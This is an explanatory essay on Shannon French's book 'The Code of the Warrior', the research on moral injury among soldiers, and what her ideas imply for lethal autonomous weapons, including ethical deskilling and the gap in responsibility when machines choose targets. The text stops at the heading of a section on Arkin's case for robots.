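# Shannon E. French's "The Code of the Warrior" and Its Bearing on Autonomous Weapons

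## What is "The Code of the Warrior" about?

*The Code of the Warrior: Exploring Warrior Values Past and Present* is a book of military ethics by the American philosopher Shannon E. French. It first appeared in 2003, and its third edition came out in 2025. French surveys the ideals of warrior cultures from Homer's Greeks to the Japanese samurai. She argues that people who kill on behalf of a society need a code of conduct, for their own good as much as for anyone else's, because it separates them from murderers.

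French earned her doctorate at Brown University. From 1997 to 2008 she taught ethics at the US Naval Academy to midshipmen, students training to become Navy and Marine Corps officers. She then moved to Case Western Reserve University in Ohio. According to her faculty page, *Shannon French*, she directed the university's ethics center until the end of 2025 and runs the first master's program in military ethics in the United States. Her research covers war and emerging technology, and she is writing a book called *Artificial Ethics*.

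*The Code of the Warrior* grew out of an elective on warrior codes that French designed in the spring of 1998, as she describes in *When Teaching the Ethics of War Is Not Academic* (2003). On the first day, she asked the midshipmen whether "murderer", "killer", "fighter", "victor" and "conqueror" were each a perfect synonym for "warrior", and why. They consistently rejected all five, French reported in *The Warrior's Code* (2001). One wrote that "victor" fails because warriors sometimes lose. Another held that fighting alone does not make someone a warrior, because a warrior follows rules. French included "murderer" to provoke them, and some grew emotional in rejecting it.

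Their reasons differ. Some wrote that murderers kill the innocent or the unarmed, others that murderers act from hate or for gain, and one that a murderer enjoys it. A soldier who hates his enemy but shoots only at armed men would be a murderer by the second standard but not by the first. French bases her own answer on restraint. A society permits its warriors to kill only certain people, and only by certain methods, at certain times and for certain reasons. In her view, warriors who ignore those limits become indistinguishable from murderers, and the society that trained them will condemn them.

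### What counts as a code

A warrior's code, as French uses the term, is the set of ideals and limits by which a warrior culture judges its own members. In a 2004 lecture that shares the book's title, *The Code of the Warrior*, French (2017) finds codes in epic poems and in the way a people describes its mythic heroes, so a code need not be a document. Religion often underlies a code, and painful rites of passage often accompany it. A code covers how warriors treat one another, the rest of their society, their enemies and the people they conquer, and it can even cover table manners.

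In many cultures the code is stricter than the morality that binds ordinary citizens, and the warriors enforce it themselves by shaming, shunning or even killing offenders. In an interview with Veterans Radio (2007), French contrasted codes with the laws of war. States agree on those laws, so a breach by one side gives the other an excuse to break them too, and an enemy that is not a state never agreed to them. A code comes from the warriors and concerns what they themselves find honorable. According to a summary of her appearance on a podcast, The Art of Manliness' *The Code of the Warrior* (2020), French described codes as more a matter of identity than of rules. The rules still matter, because French considers a definite limit the essential element of a code. For a warrior with a code, some acts stay "unthinkable, even in the most dire or extreme circumstances".

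This definition is partly a proposal about how to use the word "warrior." French wrote in 2001 that it should not describe everyone who has fought in a war, and that it would be a stronger term if people reserved it for fighters who meet further criteria. In 2015 she told an Army audience that all the cultures she had studied had a warrior code, even if it was unwritten or unspoken (Army News Service, *Warrior codes differentiate Soldiers from murderers, expert says*, 2015). That finding follows partly from her definition, since a band of fighters with no limits would not have counted as a warrior culture. The survey can still show where different peoples put the limits and how similar those limits are.

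### The traditions

The richest case is Achilles, the Greek champion in the *Iliad*, Homer's epic of the Trojan War. When the Trojan prince Hector kills Achilles's dearest friend, Patroclus, Achilles must avenge him, and by the poem's standards there is nothing dishonorable in his doing so. But he then ties Hector's corpse to his chariot and drags it around Patroclus's tomb, and the god Apollo complains that Achilles "has lost all pity and has no shame left". French reads the scene as a portrait of a man damaged by war. Achilles can no longer honor his enemy, so he no longer has honor himself, and his loss of shame is the symptom. She contrasts him with Hector, whom she described in the 2007 interview as no less vicious and effective a killer than the others on the field, but one who must still be able to go home and hug his baby son.

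"The Code of the Warrior" uses Rome as its example of warriors policing themselves. A legionary who fell asleep on watch in wartime could expect the men of his own cohort to stone him to death. French told Veterans Radio that midshipmen who read about such things come away feeling that their own institution restricts them too little. The samurai she describes is just as severe with himself, and would rather die slowly by his own hand than let his master or clan suffer for his mistake. His code also required him to declare himself openly before combat, even though stealth would have been safer.

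Several of French's examples involve an enemy who has done nothing to earn good treatment. In *The Warrior's Code Today*, the closing chapter of the second edition, French (2023) cites King Volsung of Viking legend, who cannot run from a deceitful and unworthy opponent even to regroup and fight later on better terms. A Cheyenne Peace Chief keeps to a treaty after the other side has broken it. Saladin, the sultan who took Jerusalem from the Crusaders in 1187, cannot sack the city, regardless of what the men of the First Crusade did there. These cases illustrate what French has called the most profound lesson she tries to teach, that warriors cannot put their morality in the hands of the enemy. Not all of her material fits this lesson. In the 2004 lecture, she mentions that Muslim warriors on an offensive jihad may not use fire unless their enemies use it first, which is the kind of tit-for-tat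 rule she finds too weak to rely on.

Felicia Ackerman, another philosopher, who served on French's dissertation committee (French, 2021), wrote the chapter on the knights of the Round Table. It discusses *Le Morte d'Arthur*, Sir Thomas Malory's fifteenth-century retelling of the Arthurian legends. Alan Gropman's review of the first edition in The Washington Times (2003) quotes the oath that Malory's knights swear, which requires them "never to do outrage nor murder", to give mercy to anyone who asks for it, and to help ladies and widows on pain of death.

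The martial monks and nuns of Shaolin, in China, perfect deadly skills but use them only in defense. French retells the story of how a disciple there became a master. He chose to enter a booby-trapped Corridor of Death, and could leave only by moving a red-hot, 300-pound cauldron away from the exit with his bare arms, which branded a dragon and a tiger into his skin. She compares this with the Sun Dance of the Plains nations, in which Sioux men pierced their chest muscles, tied themselves by cords to a tall pole and danced until the cords tore loose. In both, the warriors choose the ordeal to prove something to themselves. In 2001, French used the two examples to argue that American academies had softened their own rites of passage too much. Some Plains peoples also had rites for warriors returning home, with sweat lodges where a man could feel cleansed of the war before he went back to his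 family.

French thinks it hardly matters how much of the material in her survey really happened. She studies codes that people associate with a culture "in fiction or in fact", and says that modern warriors may model themselves on heroes who never lived. Publishers Weekly's review of *The Code of the Warrior* (2003) noted how much of the survey comes from literature. Epic and legend are good evidence of what a people admired, but poor evidence of how its soldiers behaved. French recognizes this. She writes that the Romans answered the shock troops of the Celtic and Germanic tribes with "unspeakable brutality", and that the Japanese claimed to be appalled by ninja tactics while showing no restraint in terrorizing their neighbors. So the survey cannot show whether armies with a code commit fewer atrocities than armies without one.

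French advises American officers to revive only those warrior traditions that agree with the Constitution. They can adopt a knight's humility and courage, for example, without his serfs or his wish to "pursue infidels". An officer who follows this advice chooses from the old codes using values he already holds. The codes give those values emotional force, because he would be ashamed to betray the legacy.

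### Three editions

The first edition of French's *The Code of the Warrior* (2003) had a foreword by John McCain, the US senator and former prisoner of war in Vietnam, and closed with the question of whether terrorists are warriors. The attacks of September 11, 2001 had made this more than an academic question. The following spring, French asked her midshipmen to write essays on why they were different from terrorists. She then had them exchange papers and attack a classmate's essay from a terrorist's point of view, an assignment they called "creepy".

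Several of them answered by appeal to the rule of distinction, under which fighters may attack other fighters but not civilians. French usually calls it noncombatant immunity. The rule forbids direct attack and does not promise civilians safety from all harm, so she needs a way to tell an unintended death from a murder. She takes it from the doctrine of double effect, which goes back to the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas. Her illustration is a police officer who fires at a man carrying a bomb onto a school bus and accidentally kills a boy who has stepped between them. The officer's act meets the doctrine's four conditions:

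- Stopping the bomber was a good act in itself.
- The boy's death was not the means of stopping him.
- The officer's only motive was to save the children.
- The lives he saved mattered at least as much as the life he took.

A killer who shoots the same boy to hurt his parents fails, because the boy's death is his means of hurting them. By this reasoning, the September 11 hijackers would have been in the wrong even if their targets had been purely military and their cause defensible, because they used planes full of passengers to reach those targets.

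French holds that someone can fight for a bad cause and still be a warrior. She counts many ordinary German soldiers of the Second World War as warriors, but excludes many, if not all, members of the SS. She accepts that terrorists think of themselves as warriors and probably do feel revulsion at killing the helpless, but says their leaders have persuaded them to treat that revulsion as a weakness. She compares this to how Heinrich Himmler, in Hannah Arendt's account, taught the SS killing squads to pity themselves for the horrors that duty made them watch. French does not count terrorists as warriors because they refuse all rules of war, above all when they target civilians.

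Gropman called the contrast "Manichean" and thought it raised more questions than it answered about how strong states had used aircraft, long-range missiles and artillery since the Second World War. He had a point. French does apply her test to American soldiers on the ground, and calls the killings at My Lai in Vietnam in 1968 murder. The air war is a harder case for her, because double effect can excuse civilian deaths that nobody intends, but not burning a city to break its people's morale. In the 2007 interview French said that the carpet bombing of the Second World War and the atomic bomb were very indiscriminate and killed a lot of civilians, but she did not say whether the crews had crossed her line. Applied evenly, her test would draw a line within the armed forces she teaches as well as between them and al-Qaeda.

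French's second edition (2017) has a chapter on Saladin and the warriors of Islam. The Cove's *The Code of the Warrior*, an entry on an Australian Army reading list, gives drones, cyber warfare and bio-enhanced troops as subjects of the book. In the title of the final chapter, French asks whether we need new ethics of war, and she answers "no, absolutely not". A cyberattack with physical effects falls under the same standards of targeting and proportion as older weapons. Enhanced troops raise serious worries about consent, but enhancement is not new, since the Celts drank a brew to bring on their battle frenzy.

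She gives the same kind of answer about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human decision once somebody activates them. In later work she calls them LAWS, for lethal autonomous weapons systems. She writes that such a weapon may resemble a land mine or a guided missile, depending on its sophistication, and that the ethics that apply to those will apply to it. Yet she also objects to genuinely autonomous weapons, because they take the human out of the decision. They replace an arrangement with a human in the loop, in which a person must approve each attack before it happens. This edition also uses a newer term, "moral injury", for the harm French fears, which she called "moral damage" in 2004. It means lasting psychological harm from doing, allowing or being betrayed into something one believes wrong.

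French's third edition (2025) adds a chapter on Shaka, the Zulu ruler of the early nineteenth century. Her course covered the Zulus by 2003, but the second edition had no chapter on them. According to the publisher's description on the bookseller Readings' page for *The Code of the Warrior*, the new chapter distinguishes the warrior from the strongman, a term that ordinarily means a leader who rules by force. French also updated the last chapter and the first, where she explains why warriors need a code.

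## Why does French think a code protects the warrior who keeps it?

A code forbids some acts that might help a warrior win, so French has to explain why a warrior should want one. She did so in the 2004 lecture to cadets at the US Air Force Academy. She discussed a case then in the news, in which a Marine in Iraq may have shot a wounded, unarmed insurgent, and said the question was whether this was war or murder. She then gave her reasons for restraint, starting with those that concern other people.

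### Reasons that depend on other people

The most obvious reason for a warrior's code is to spare the innocent. French says that innocent people die in every war, but that without a code they become easy targets for atrocity.

The usual argument for sparing enemy prisoners and respecting the enemy's dead is reciprocity. An army treats captured enemies well in the hope that its own men will get the same treatment, or because it fears reprisals. French calls this reasoning "disturbingly conditional", since it gives soldiers no reason to show restraint against an enemy who never will. When British troops first met the hit-and-hide tactics of the American colonial militia, for example, some responded by torturing and killing civilians.

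In the closing chapter of the second edition, French explains why reciprocity works worst between unequal sides. Evenly matched states can agree on rules that burden both about equally, but a much weaker side may give up its only chance of winning by agreeing to the same rules. She imagines a boxing match between Muhammad Ali and Sheldon Cooper, the nerd from the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory*, who could win only by smuggling in a syringe of sedative. Sheldon might still want a rule that stops Ali from beating him to death, but a fighter who is ready to die for his cause does not need even that protection.

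Restraint also keeps peace possible, because atrocities breed personal hatreds that can last for generations, but that matters only to a side that wants peace. Finally, French finds public opinion as unreliable as reciprocity as a reason for restraint. Some governments do not care what foreigners think, and others expect to hide what they do. A democracy that worries about its own voters may cover up its soldiers' crimes.

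French accepts these reasons. She argues in the same chapter that torture and indefinite detention after September 11 helped America's enemies to recruit, and that there is no evidence they made anyone safer. But she calls all of these reasons external to the warriors themselves. She wants a reason for soldiers to keep the code for their own sake, whatever the enemy does.

### The harm to the killer

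French thinks warriors need a code because societies condemn murder but train some of their members to kill. Those members grew up with the same values as everyone else and have to live by them again after the war, so they need a way to distinguish what they did from what a serial killer does. A code provides one by making some killing a duty and forbidding the rest. A warrior who has kept to it can respect himself and expect the respect of the people he fought for. French calls the code a "lifeline" by which warriors can pull themselves out of war and back into society.

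In her 2001 paper, French described the danger mainly as psychological damage, including "tremendous self-loathing". By 2004 she had added that the power to kill with impunity can corrupt a person's character. These two harms do not always go together. A man who shoots prisoners and sleeps well afterward has escaped the suffering, but by French's standards he is in a worse state than the man who cannot sleep. She thinks warriors who can still feel shame have not lost their humanity, which is why the shameless Achilles worries her. Studies of veterans' symptoms can therefore test only her claim about suffering.

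Two of French's stories come from fighter pilots of the Second World War. After she spoke to a civic club in Maryland, an old man whom she calls Dan told her that he had commanded a squadron over Tokyo near the end of the war. One of his pilots broke formation, against orders, and strafed civilians who were struggling to board trains out of the city. When they got back, nobody in the squadron would speak to him. The pilot died in combat two days later. "And, God help us, we were glad," said Dan, in tears some sixty years later. The story shows how strongly comrades can enforce a code, and that men who had done nothing wrong felt ashamed. French does not report what the pilot felt, so the story does not show how the killing affected him.

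In 1989, a pilot told French's father that he had watched a German airman shoot a comrade who was hanging from his parachute. The pilot went after the German, forced him to bail out, and shot him in his parachute too. He said that it had felt good, then admitted that he had cried. It had haunted him for more than forty years, even though, on a tit-for-tat view, he had done nothing that the German had not done first.

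French concludes that a code is a warrior's only protection against becoming what he hates, so trainers must never make it depend on how the enemy behaves. She writes that nothing the Taliban do to dead Marines could permit a Marine to urinate on a dead Taliban fighter.

French does not think one crime always ruins a person for good. When a student asked whether a warrior who had become a murderer could ever recover his standing, she answered that it depends a great deal on how he reacts. He may be able to restore his sense of honor if he rejects what he did, but if he makes excuses, he may persuade himself that killing an unarmed civilian was never really different from killing an enemy in a firefight.

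### Shay, Grossman and Gray

French's main evidence in the lecture comes from three authors. Jonathan Shay, a psychiatrist who treated American veterans of Vietnam, concluded that the most severe post-traumatic stress came from violent experiences that also involved "the betrayal of 'what's right'". French takes this to cover dishonorable acts by the veteran, his comrades or his commanders. Dave Grossman, a retired Army officer, interviewed Vietnam veterans. Those who had kept their respect for the Vietnamese, including some who had married Vietnamese women, seemed to be leading happy and productive lives. Those who still thought of the Vietnamese as "less than animals" had not been able to leave the war behind. J. Glenn Gray, who fought in the Second World War, wrote in his book *The Warriors* that a soldier who sees his enemy as a beast cannot become morally reconciled to what he has done.

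Accounts like these are good evidence that the injury exists and of how the men who have it understand it, but much weaker evidence of how common it is or what causes it. Shay met the veterans who needed treatment and could not count those who had done the same things and felt fine. Grossman's comparison has a further problem, because he spoke to the men years after the war. Respect for the enemy may have helped them recover, but a man whose life is going well may also find it easier to think well of the people he fought. Shay's remarks also fit the second possibility, because he describes honoring the enemy as a step in veterans' recovery. None of the three compared soldiers who had a strong code with soldiers who had none, which is the comparison French's claim needs.

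French later acknowledged part of this gap. In *Dehumanizing the Enemy*, she and the cognitive scientist Anthony Jack say that more work is needed to establish direct links between dehumanizing an enemy and disorders such as PTSD. They also complicate the lecture's advice, because they doubt that armies can train soldiers to kill effectively without some dehumanization. They argue that soldiers should put certain moral responses aside during combat, and that leaders should then deliberately help them see the enemy as human again. French and Jack compare what they are asking of soldiers to walking a tightrope. In an article from Case Western Reserve University, Jack suggested training troops to "objectify in response to a circumstance rather than a person". A soldier would treat the man aiming at him as a threat to remove, and would stop once the man dropped his rifle.

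### Research on moral injury

Since 2004, researchers have tested the claim about suffering more directly. The study that best fits French's argument compared killing within the rules of war with events that violate them. *Justice in war doctrine predicts which combat events will negatively affect service members*, by Krauss, Zust and Adler, summarizes the results, which the three and their colleagues published in 2020. A group of 402 American soldiers from a recently deployed unit filled in two surveys, 13 months apart. Forty percent felt responsible for killing an enemy combatant, and these soldiers showed no pattern of worse mental health in either survey. If anything, they were prouder of having fought. Thirty-five percent, perhaps including some of the same soldiers, reported "unjust war events", such as killing civilians or seeing unnecessary brutality. They did worse on all 12 measures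 in the first survey, including suicidal thoughts. The link was weaker but still present in the second survey.

This is roughly what French would predict, except that the most common unjust event was being unable to help women and children in need, which a soldier can experience even if he keeps his code perfectly.

A much larger Norwegian study had broadly similar results. Nordstrand, Noll and colleagues (2025), in *Killing in Combat as a Potentially Morally Injurious Event*, compared 4,053 veterans of Afghanistan with 10,605 who had served as peacekeepers in Lebanon. Among the peacekeepers, having killed someone predicted PTSD, depression, anxiety, insomnia, heavier drinking and a lower quality of life, even after the researchers accounted for personal danger and witnessing death. It predicted none of these among the Afghanistan veterans. In Norwegian SciTech News' *Soldiers can cope with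 killing* (2025), Nordstrand attributed the difference to what each group expected. In this view, killing does harm mainly when it breaks the norms of the group and the guidelines of the mission.

The explanation is plausible, but the study does not prove it. Only a small minority of the veterans had killed anyone. The two missions also took place in different decades, and the troops had prepared for different amounts of combat.

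Research on moral injury is weaker than its popularity suggests. Litz (2025), who led the 2009 paper that gave the concept its current form, calls the science "immature" in *Moral injury*. He counted 2,569 publications since then with "moral injury" in the title, of which only 331 were peer-reviewed empirical studies. Most research asks people about past events and present symptoms in a single survey, so a veteran's current distress may affect what he remembers. The most widely used questionnaire also combines whether something happened and whether it bothered the person into one score. Litz says studies with this scale suggest small to moderate associations between the events it asks about and symptoms. An older meta-analysis, *Moral Injury and Mental Health*, covered 59 articles and found mostly moderate to large effects, but it measured how moral injury is associated with other mental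 health problems, which already overlap with it.

Estimates of how many veterans have a moral injury are fairly low. *The prevalence of moral distress and moral injury among U.S. veterans* (2025) surveyed 3,002 veterans using a newer scale and found moral injury in 5.9 percent of them, and in 13.1 percent of those who had been through a potentially injurious event, according to the Center for Deployment Psychology's *Staff Perspective*. The commentary's writer wondered whether veterans had underreported things they did themselves. In a Swedish study, *The prevalence and long-term effects of PTSD and moral injury*, only eight of the 504 veterans who described a morally challenging situation scored above the cutoff.

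Many of these injuries have little to do with the veteran's own conduct. In two national surveys that Litz cites, between 11 and 19 percent of American veterans reported a transgression of their own, while between 26 and 41 percent reported a betrayal. Several of the Swedish veterans described orders that stopped them from helping, such as a refusal to fly a badly wounded civilian woman to their hospital. Even if a personal code keeps a soldier from committing a crime, his commanders can still betray him, and he may feel the betrayal more because of his high standards.

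Killing still deserves attention of its own. In August 2026, *JAMA Psychiatry* published a trial of a therapy for veterans troubled by having killed. According to *Treating Moral Injury* (Angelo, 2026), veterans who received it reported better outcomes than those who received a more general therapy.

### Can a cruel code protect too?

The Norwegian explanation creates a problem for French. If killing harms those who do it mainly when it breaks their group's norms, then a code that permits massacre should protect the men who carry it out. The British Psychological Society raised a related worry about the study, asking whether soldiers unharmed by killing enemies might be more willing to kill captives or civilians they have come to see as the enemy.

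Some evidence suggests that cruelty can leave people untroubled. *Treating Traumatized Offenders and Veterans by Means of Narrative Exposure Therapy* cites low rates of trauma among some former combatants and child soldiers, but it also cites a study in which Vietnam veterans who had killed scored much higher for PTSD than those who had not, even after allowing for the intensity of battle. *Appetitive Aggression as a Resilience Factor against Trauma Disorders*, a study of German veterans of the Second World War, suggests that the results differ partly because fighters who come to find violence appealing seem less likely to develop a trauma disorder.

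French replies that indoctrination seldom removes people's revulsion but teaches them to misread it, as Himmler taught the SS to do. She and Jack cite the historian Christopher Browning's study of Reserve Police Battalion 101, whose members murdered Jews in occupied Poland. Most of them did not think they were doing wrong, because legitimate authority had approved the killing, yet they suffered a wide range of psychological harm. This is a good answer for men like them, but not for those who learn to enjoy killing. French can say only that such people have lost their humanity, which is a moral judgment and will not worry a killer who does not share it. So her argument gives a selfish reason for restraint only to people who already have a conscience.

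The historical examples in French's own lecture raise the same difficulty. They include Japanese warriors who terrorized their neighbors, and white settlers in America who used biological weapons and attempted genocide against the native peoples. She presents these cases as warnings of what happens when people treat an enemy's different values as an excuse to ignore their own. But they could equally show that the codes had never covered outsiders, in which case the men who committed the atrocities did not break their code.

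French's advice to revive only the traditions that agree with the Constitution would rule such codes out, but the claim would then be that a warrior is protected by having a good code, rather than by having any code at all.

The philosophers Matthew Talbert and Jessica Wolfendale think that even good virtues are easy to misuse. In their 2019 book *War Crimes*, they argue that crimes in the heat of battle are rare compared with organized torture, rape and genocide, and that people who commit the organized crimes often believe duty and honor require them. If so, more training in loyalty and duty would do little to prevent those crimes. Woodside, who is at West Point, suspects in a review of the same name that they understate the crimes of the heat of battle, but he calls this their most important insight. He agrees that teachers should show soldiers how others have used military virtues to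 justify crimes. French was already doing something like this when she made her midshipmen argue as terrorists.

### Warriors and civilians

Another complaint is that calling soldiers warriors encourages them to think they are better than other people. French does want them to feel elite, and in 2001 she criticized the service academies for avoiding any lesson that might make students feel superior to civilians. She replied that a warrior, like a firefighter, can be immensely proud of his work and still respect excellent coaches and scholars. She also warned warriors not to assume that civilians lack an equally demanding code just because no military court enforces it.

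In *Toxic Warrior Identity, Accountability, and Moral Risk*, Wolfendale and Portis (2021) worry more about supervision than about respect. They argue that a distorted warrior identity can lead soldiers to take rules and oversight less seriously, especially in duties that have nothing to do with combat. Portis had such a duty in Iraq in 2007. He regularly collected between $10,000 and $100,000 in cash to pay local contractors, which he carried in his backpack, and nobody checked whether the contractors received it all. He was honest, but Michael Nguyen, a West Point classmate with the same job, stole nearly $700,000 and might have gotten away with it if he had not spent the money so lavishly. Wolfendale and Portis conclude that it is irresponsible to rely on an officer's inner code when nobody is watching him. They see no good reason to think that soldiers resist temptation better than other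 people.

French's reply about firefighters does not answer this point. She also writes that it is "never the military" that pushes for policies that violate American values, and Wolfendale and Portis distrust that kind of confidence. Under the codes she admires, fellow warriors supervise one another, but this works only if they see the crime and object to it, as Dan's squadron did. At My Lai, the men on the ground were doing the killing, and Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot flying overhead, stopped them. He landed and ordered his crew to take up firing positions against the other Americans while the survivors got away. When people asked him why, he did not mention a code, but said that he had seen a soldier murder a Vietnamese boy and that he had a son of the same age at home.

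## What does French think is lost when machines take lethal decisions?

French has doubts about whether machines can tell soldiers from civilians, as do many others who write about autonomous weapons, but some of her objections would stand even if the weapons never misidentified anyone. These objections concern the people who hand over the decision to kill, and she raised the earliest of them before she wrote about AI.

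### Killing from a distance

In her 2004 lecture, French told the Air Force cadets that people who drop bombs or fire missiles need a code as much as the infantry do. The danger to them is how easily they can take lives. She said that technology separates them from the results and so "cheats them of the chance to absorb and reckon with" what they have done. A warrior cannot judge his conduct by a code if the killing never seems real to him.

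French drew on *Virtual War*, a book about Kosovo by the journalist and scholar Michael Ignatieff. He worried about conflicts in which one side can kill many people from the air at little risk to itself. In his view, those who fight this way start to see war "as a surgical scalpel and not a bloodstained sword", and so deceive themselves about what they are doing. French added that if warriors think of their enemies as blips on a screen, their sense of taking part in something honorable may be too fragile to last. She asked them to remember that some of their targets are human beings, and argued that strict rules about whom to attack matter more as the distance from those targets grows.

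French thought warriors could still act honorably when fighting from a distance. People have distrusted long-range weapons for centuries, and in 1139 Pope Innocent II threatened to excommunicate anyone who used a crossbow. French suggested that this distrust may have led some modern warriors, such as the fighter pilots who compared themselves to knights, to adopt an especially demanding code. Her example is Hugh Dowding, later a strategist of the Battle of Britain. In the First World War his squadron brought down a German aircraft, and British ground troops shot the two crewmen as they climbed out of the wreck. Dowding was appalled and, though no law required it, gathered the dead men's belongings and dropped them behind enemy lines with a note giving the exact location of the bodies.

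The story shows that a man who fights with advanced machines can keep a code. It is weaker evidence about the effect of distance, because Dowding saw the two men die. Dan's squadron was also close enough to know what its pilot had done to the crowd at the station. French worries most about killers who see nothing, and neither story is about them.

### Ethical deskilling

An autonomous weapon distances the soldier from the decision as well as from the victim. French and Lindsay (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making*, warn that this could lead to ethical deskilling, in which soldiers lose their moral judgment because machines leave them no decisions to practice on.

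French and Lindsay start from how armed forces teach ethics. Many give recruits a code of virtues, such as courage, integrity and loyalty, and reinforce it until it becomes part of who the recruits are. They want soldiers to act well by habit, without having to look up a rule. Aristotle held that moral virtue "comes about as a result of habit". The philosopher Shannon Vallor, from whom French and Lindsay take the idea of deskilling, adds that a virtuous person must not only know how to act well but do so reliably and out of concern for what is good. French and Lindsay compare virtues to muscles, which weaken without exercise, and a soldier who only watches a machine decide doesn't exercise them. Here French's work on AI comes closest to *The Code of the Warrior*, where warriors also absorb a code until some acts become unthinkable.

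Their example of a neglected skill is navigation by the stars. The US Naval Academy stopped requiring it once GPS was in use, then restored the requirement after hearing from the fleet. An enemy might jam or hack the satellite signal, and a sailor who can find his position from the stars can also tell when the electronic system is wrong. Similarly, soldiers who have not weighed a hard decision for years might fail to notice that a machine was moving toward an unlawful attack. They also could not learn much from the machine, because most people cannot follow how such systems reach their decisions.

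Unlike that harm, the loss that French and Lindsay consider the most detrimental occurs even when the machines work well. Good habits stay with people after they leave the service and help them in every part of life, and they assume that most recruits hope serving will make them better people. An army that gives its hard decisions to machines takes away recruits' chance to develop those habits and improve in this way.

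The Navy's solution suggests a limit to the argument, though. The Navy kept GPS and also taught celestial navigation, so an army might use autonomous weapons and preserve its soldiers' judgment through training. French taught the ethics of killing in a classroom. Few soldiers regularly have to decide whether to kill someone, so most of their moral habits must come from other parts of their work. French and Lindsay offer an analogy but don't provide measurements of soldiers' judgment before and after automation.

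Alexander (2025), in *Conscientious Centaurs*, quotes the defense writer Christian Brose, who expects the opposite effect. Brose thinks that machines will take over technical tasks and free more people to concentrate on the ethics of war. French and Lindsay could accept this for tasks such as sorting data. But deciding whom to kill is an ethical task, not a technical one, and a soldier who gives it up loses the ethical work that Brose wants him to have time for.

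Vallor extends the worry from soldiers to the societies that send them. *War and Technology* quotes with approval her argument that lethal robots would let a privileged minority detach itself even further from horrors that the rest of humanity must endure. Vallor finds this inconsistent with courage, justice and empathy.

### The moral vacuum

French takes another objection from the political theorist Elke Schwarz, who wrote in 2018 that military technology can create a "moral vacuum" in which "certain parameters of harm are no one's responsibility", because technology has determined that the harm is permissible. Schwarz's example is a signature strike, an attack on someone whose pattern of life an algorithm has classified as resembling a terrorist's. Nobody can easily check whether the classification was right. The vacuum arises where the law and existing moral guidance don't cover a case,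 and Schwarz observes that this is exactly when somebody needs to take responsibility.

French and Lindsay describe how accountability could be lost. If a system designed to follow the laws of war offered troops only one target and innocent people died, investigators could blame the manufacturer, the programmers or the technician on the ground, and might end up holding nobody responsible. The philosopher Patrick Lin has considered whether the law could treat robots as "quasi-agents" with diminished responsibility, a category that usually includes children. French and Lindsay doubt that this would help, because punishing a robot would make nobody feel safer. They would keep AI out of the decision so that the humans in charge remain culpable.

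Alexander points out that a company commander answers for what his Marines do, even though he cannot control each of them once the fighting starts. Perhaps whoever launches an autonomous weapon could answer for it in the same way, though a commander's guilt usually depends on what he ordered, knew or should have prevented. A Marine who shoots a prisoner is guilty even if his commander is not, but if a machine does the shooting and the commander took every reasonable care, there may be nobody to blame.

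In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, Schwarz (2026) finds that a decade or more of scholarship has not closed this gap. She complains that most of the effort goes into making systems comply with the law, even though a lawful act can still be wrong. She sees responsibility as a relation in which one person answers to another.

A weapon that struck only lawful targets would leave fewer wrongs to blame anyone for. But somebody would still have to make judgments such as how many civilian deaths a target justifies, for which the law gives no exact figure. French does not connect the moral vacuum to her book, but her ideas about warrior codes apply to it. A code protects a warrior by helping him distinguish the killings that duty required from murder, and he cannot do this for a death that nobody decided on.

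### Could machines spare soldiers the harm?

The book's argument can also support the use of autonomous weapons. If a code exists chiefly to protect the humanity of those who kill, a machine does not need one, because it has no humanity to lose. Just as armies use bomb-disposal robots to protect soldiers from injury, they might use robots that kill to protect soldiers from the guilt of killing.

The defense analyst Paul Scharre, whom Alexander quotes, reasons that if autonomous weapons "bore the burden of killing", fewer soldiers would presumably suffer moral injury. Massimiliano Cappuccio and two colleagues argue that armies have a moral duty to use such weapons for this reason. The objection is especially awkward for French because she suggested in 2004 that the harm to warriors may be the most compelling reason for restraint.

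Scharre also thinks that someone should bear the moral burden of war, and asks "what sort of people would we be" if we handed it to machines. French would share this worry, but it is about character and does not settle whether soldiers would suffer less.

French's closest reply on suffering is a discussion of military medics in *War and Technology*. Drawing on work by Sara Gaines, French considers an AI system that would help medics decide which of the wounded to treat. A medic in the field is both a soldier and a caregiver, and his orders may require him to leave a casualty he would otherwise treat. Letting a machine make the choice might seem to relieve him of guilt.

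Gaines and French doubt that letting a machine decide would spare a medic guilt. Unless he fully agreed with the machine, he could still feel that he had failed the casualty, and he might wonder whether he should have overridden it. Gaines adds that survivors often feel they could have chosen differently even when they had no other option.

This reply applies best to a soldier who watches an autonomous weapon through a camera and can call it off, since he too may later ask himself why he did not. It applies poorly to someone who launches a weapon and never learns whom it killed. A medic also has a duty to care for the casualty in front of him, while a soldier has no such duty to an enemy who is still fighting. For the objection to hold, machines need only prevent more moral injury than they cause. French and Gaines give reasons to doubt that they would, but no figures. French thought a usable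 triage system was still a long way off.

The nearest real evidence comes from drone crews, who kill from thousands of miles away, though people still make every decision. Alexander cites a study by Jean Otto and Bryant Webber, who found that US Air Force drone pilots and pilots of manned aircraft did not differ significantly in their rates of mental health diagnoses, including PTSD. In a later article, Rajiv Saini and two colleagues report that studies have consistently found more psychiatric symptoms among drone crews. One possible reason is how much the crews see. A former wing commander at Creech, the Nevada base that runs most of the Air Force's drone missions, said the fighting was "not really 8,000 miles away, it's 18 inches away".

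These results count against French's fear that distant warriors would not feel the weight of what they do, at least when they have a good camera, but support her view that such warriors need protection. They are weaker evidence about autonomous weapons, because drone crews choose their own targets and a diagnosis does not show whether killing was the cause.

In an article he calls a "theoretical exploration", Alexander, a Navy chaplain and former infantry officer, argues that soldiers may feel responsible even when the machine decides. In his view, people become "enmeshed" with the machines they work with. Bomb-disposal teams in Iraq and Afghanistan named their robots and sometimes held funerals for them. One team sent its robot for repair and asked the workshop to mend its parts instead of replacing them, so that it would still be the same robot. On rare occasions, soldiers put themselves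 in danger to protect a robot.

He also borrows a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a truck driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel terrible, and something would seem wrong with him if he did not. The owner of a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian would probably feel much the same, and so might a soldier whose weapon killed a civilian.

Mourning a robot is very different from feeling guilty for what it did, and a soldier might just as easily blame the machine. The truck driver is a better comparison, but he regrets an accident. If a weapon made no mistakes, its operator would have only the lawful killing of enemy fighters on his conscience. The American soldiers in the study that Krauss, Zust and Adler summarize showed no pattern of worse mental health after such killing.

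The same finding weakens the claim that machines would spare soldiers harm. If lawful killing does soldiers little harm, they would benefit mainly from no longer committing wrongful killings. So the benefit depends on whether machines would kill fewer civilians than soldiers do.

### Arkin's case for robots

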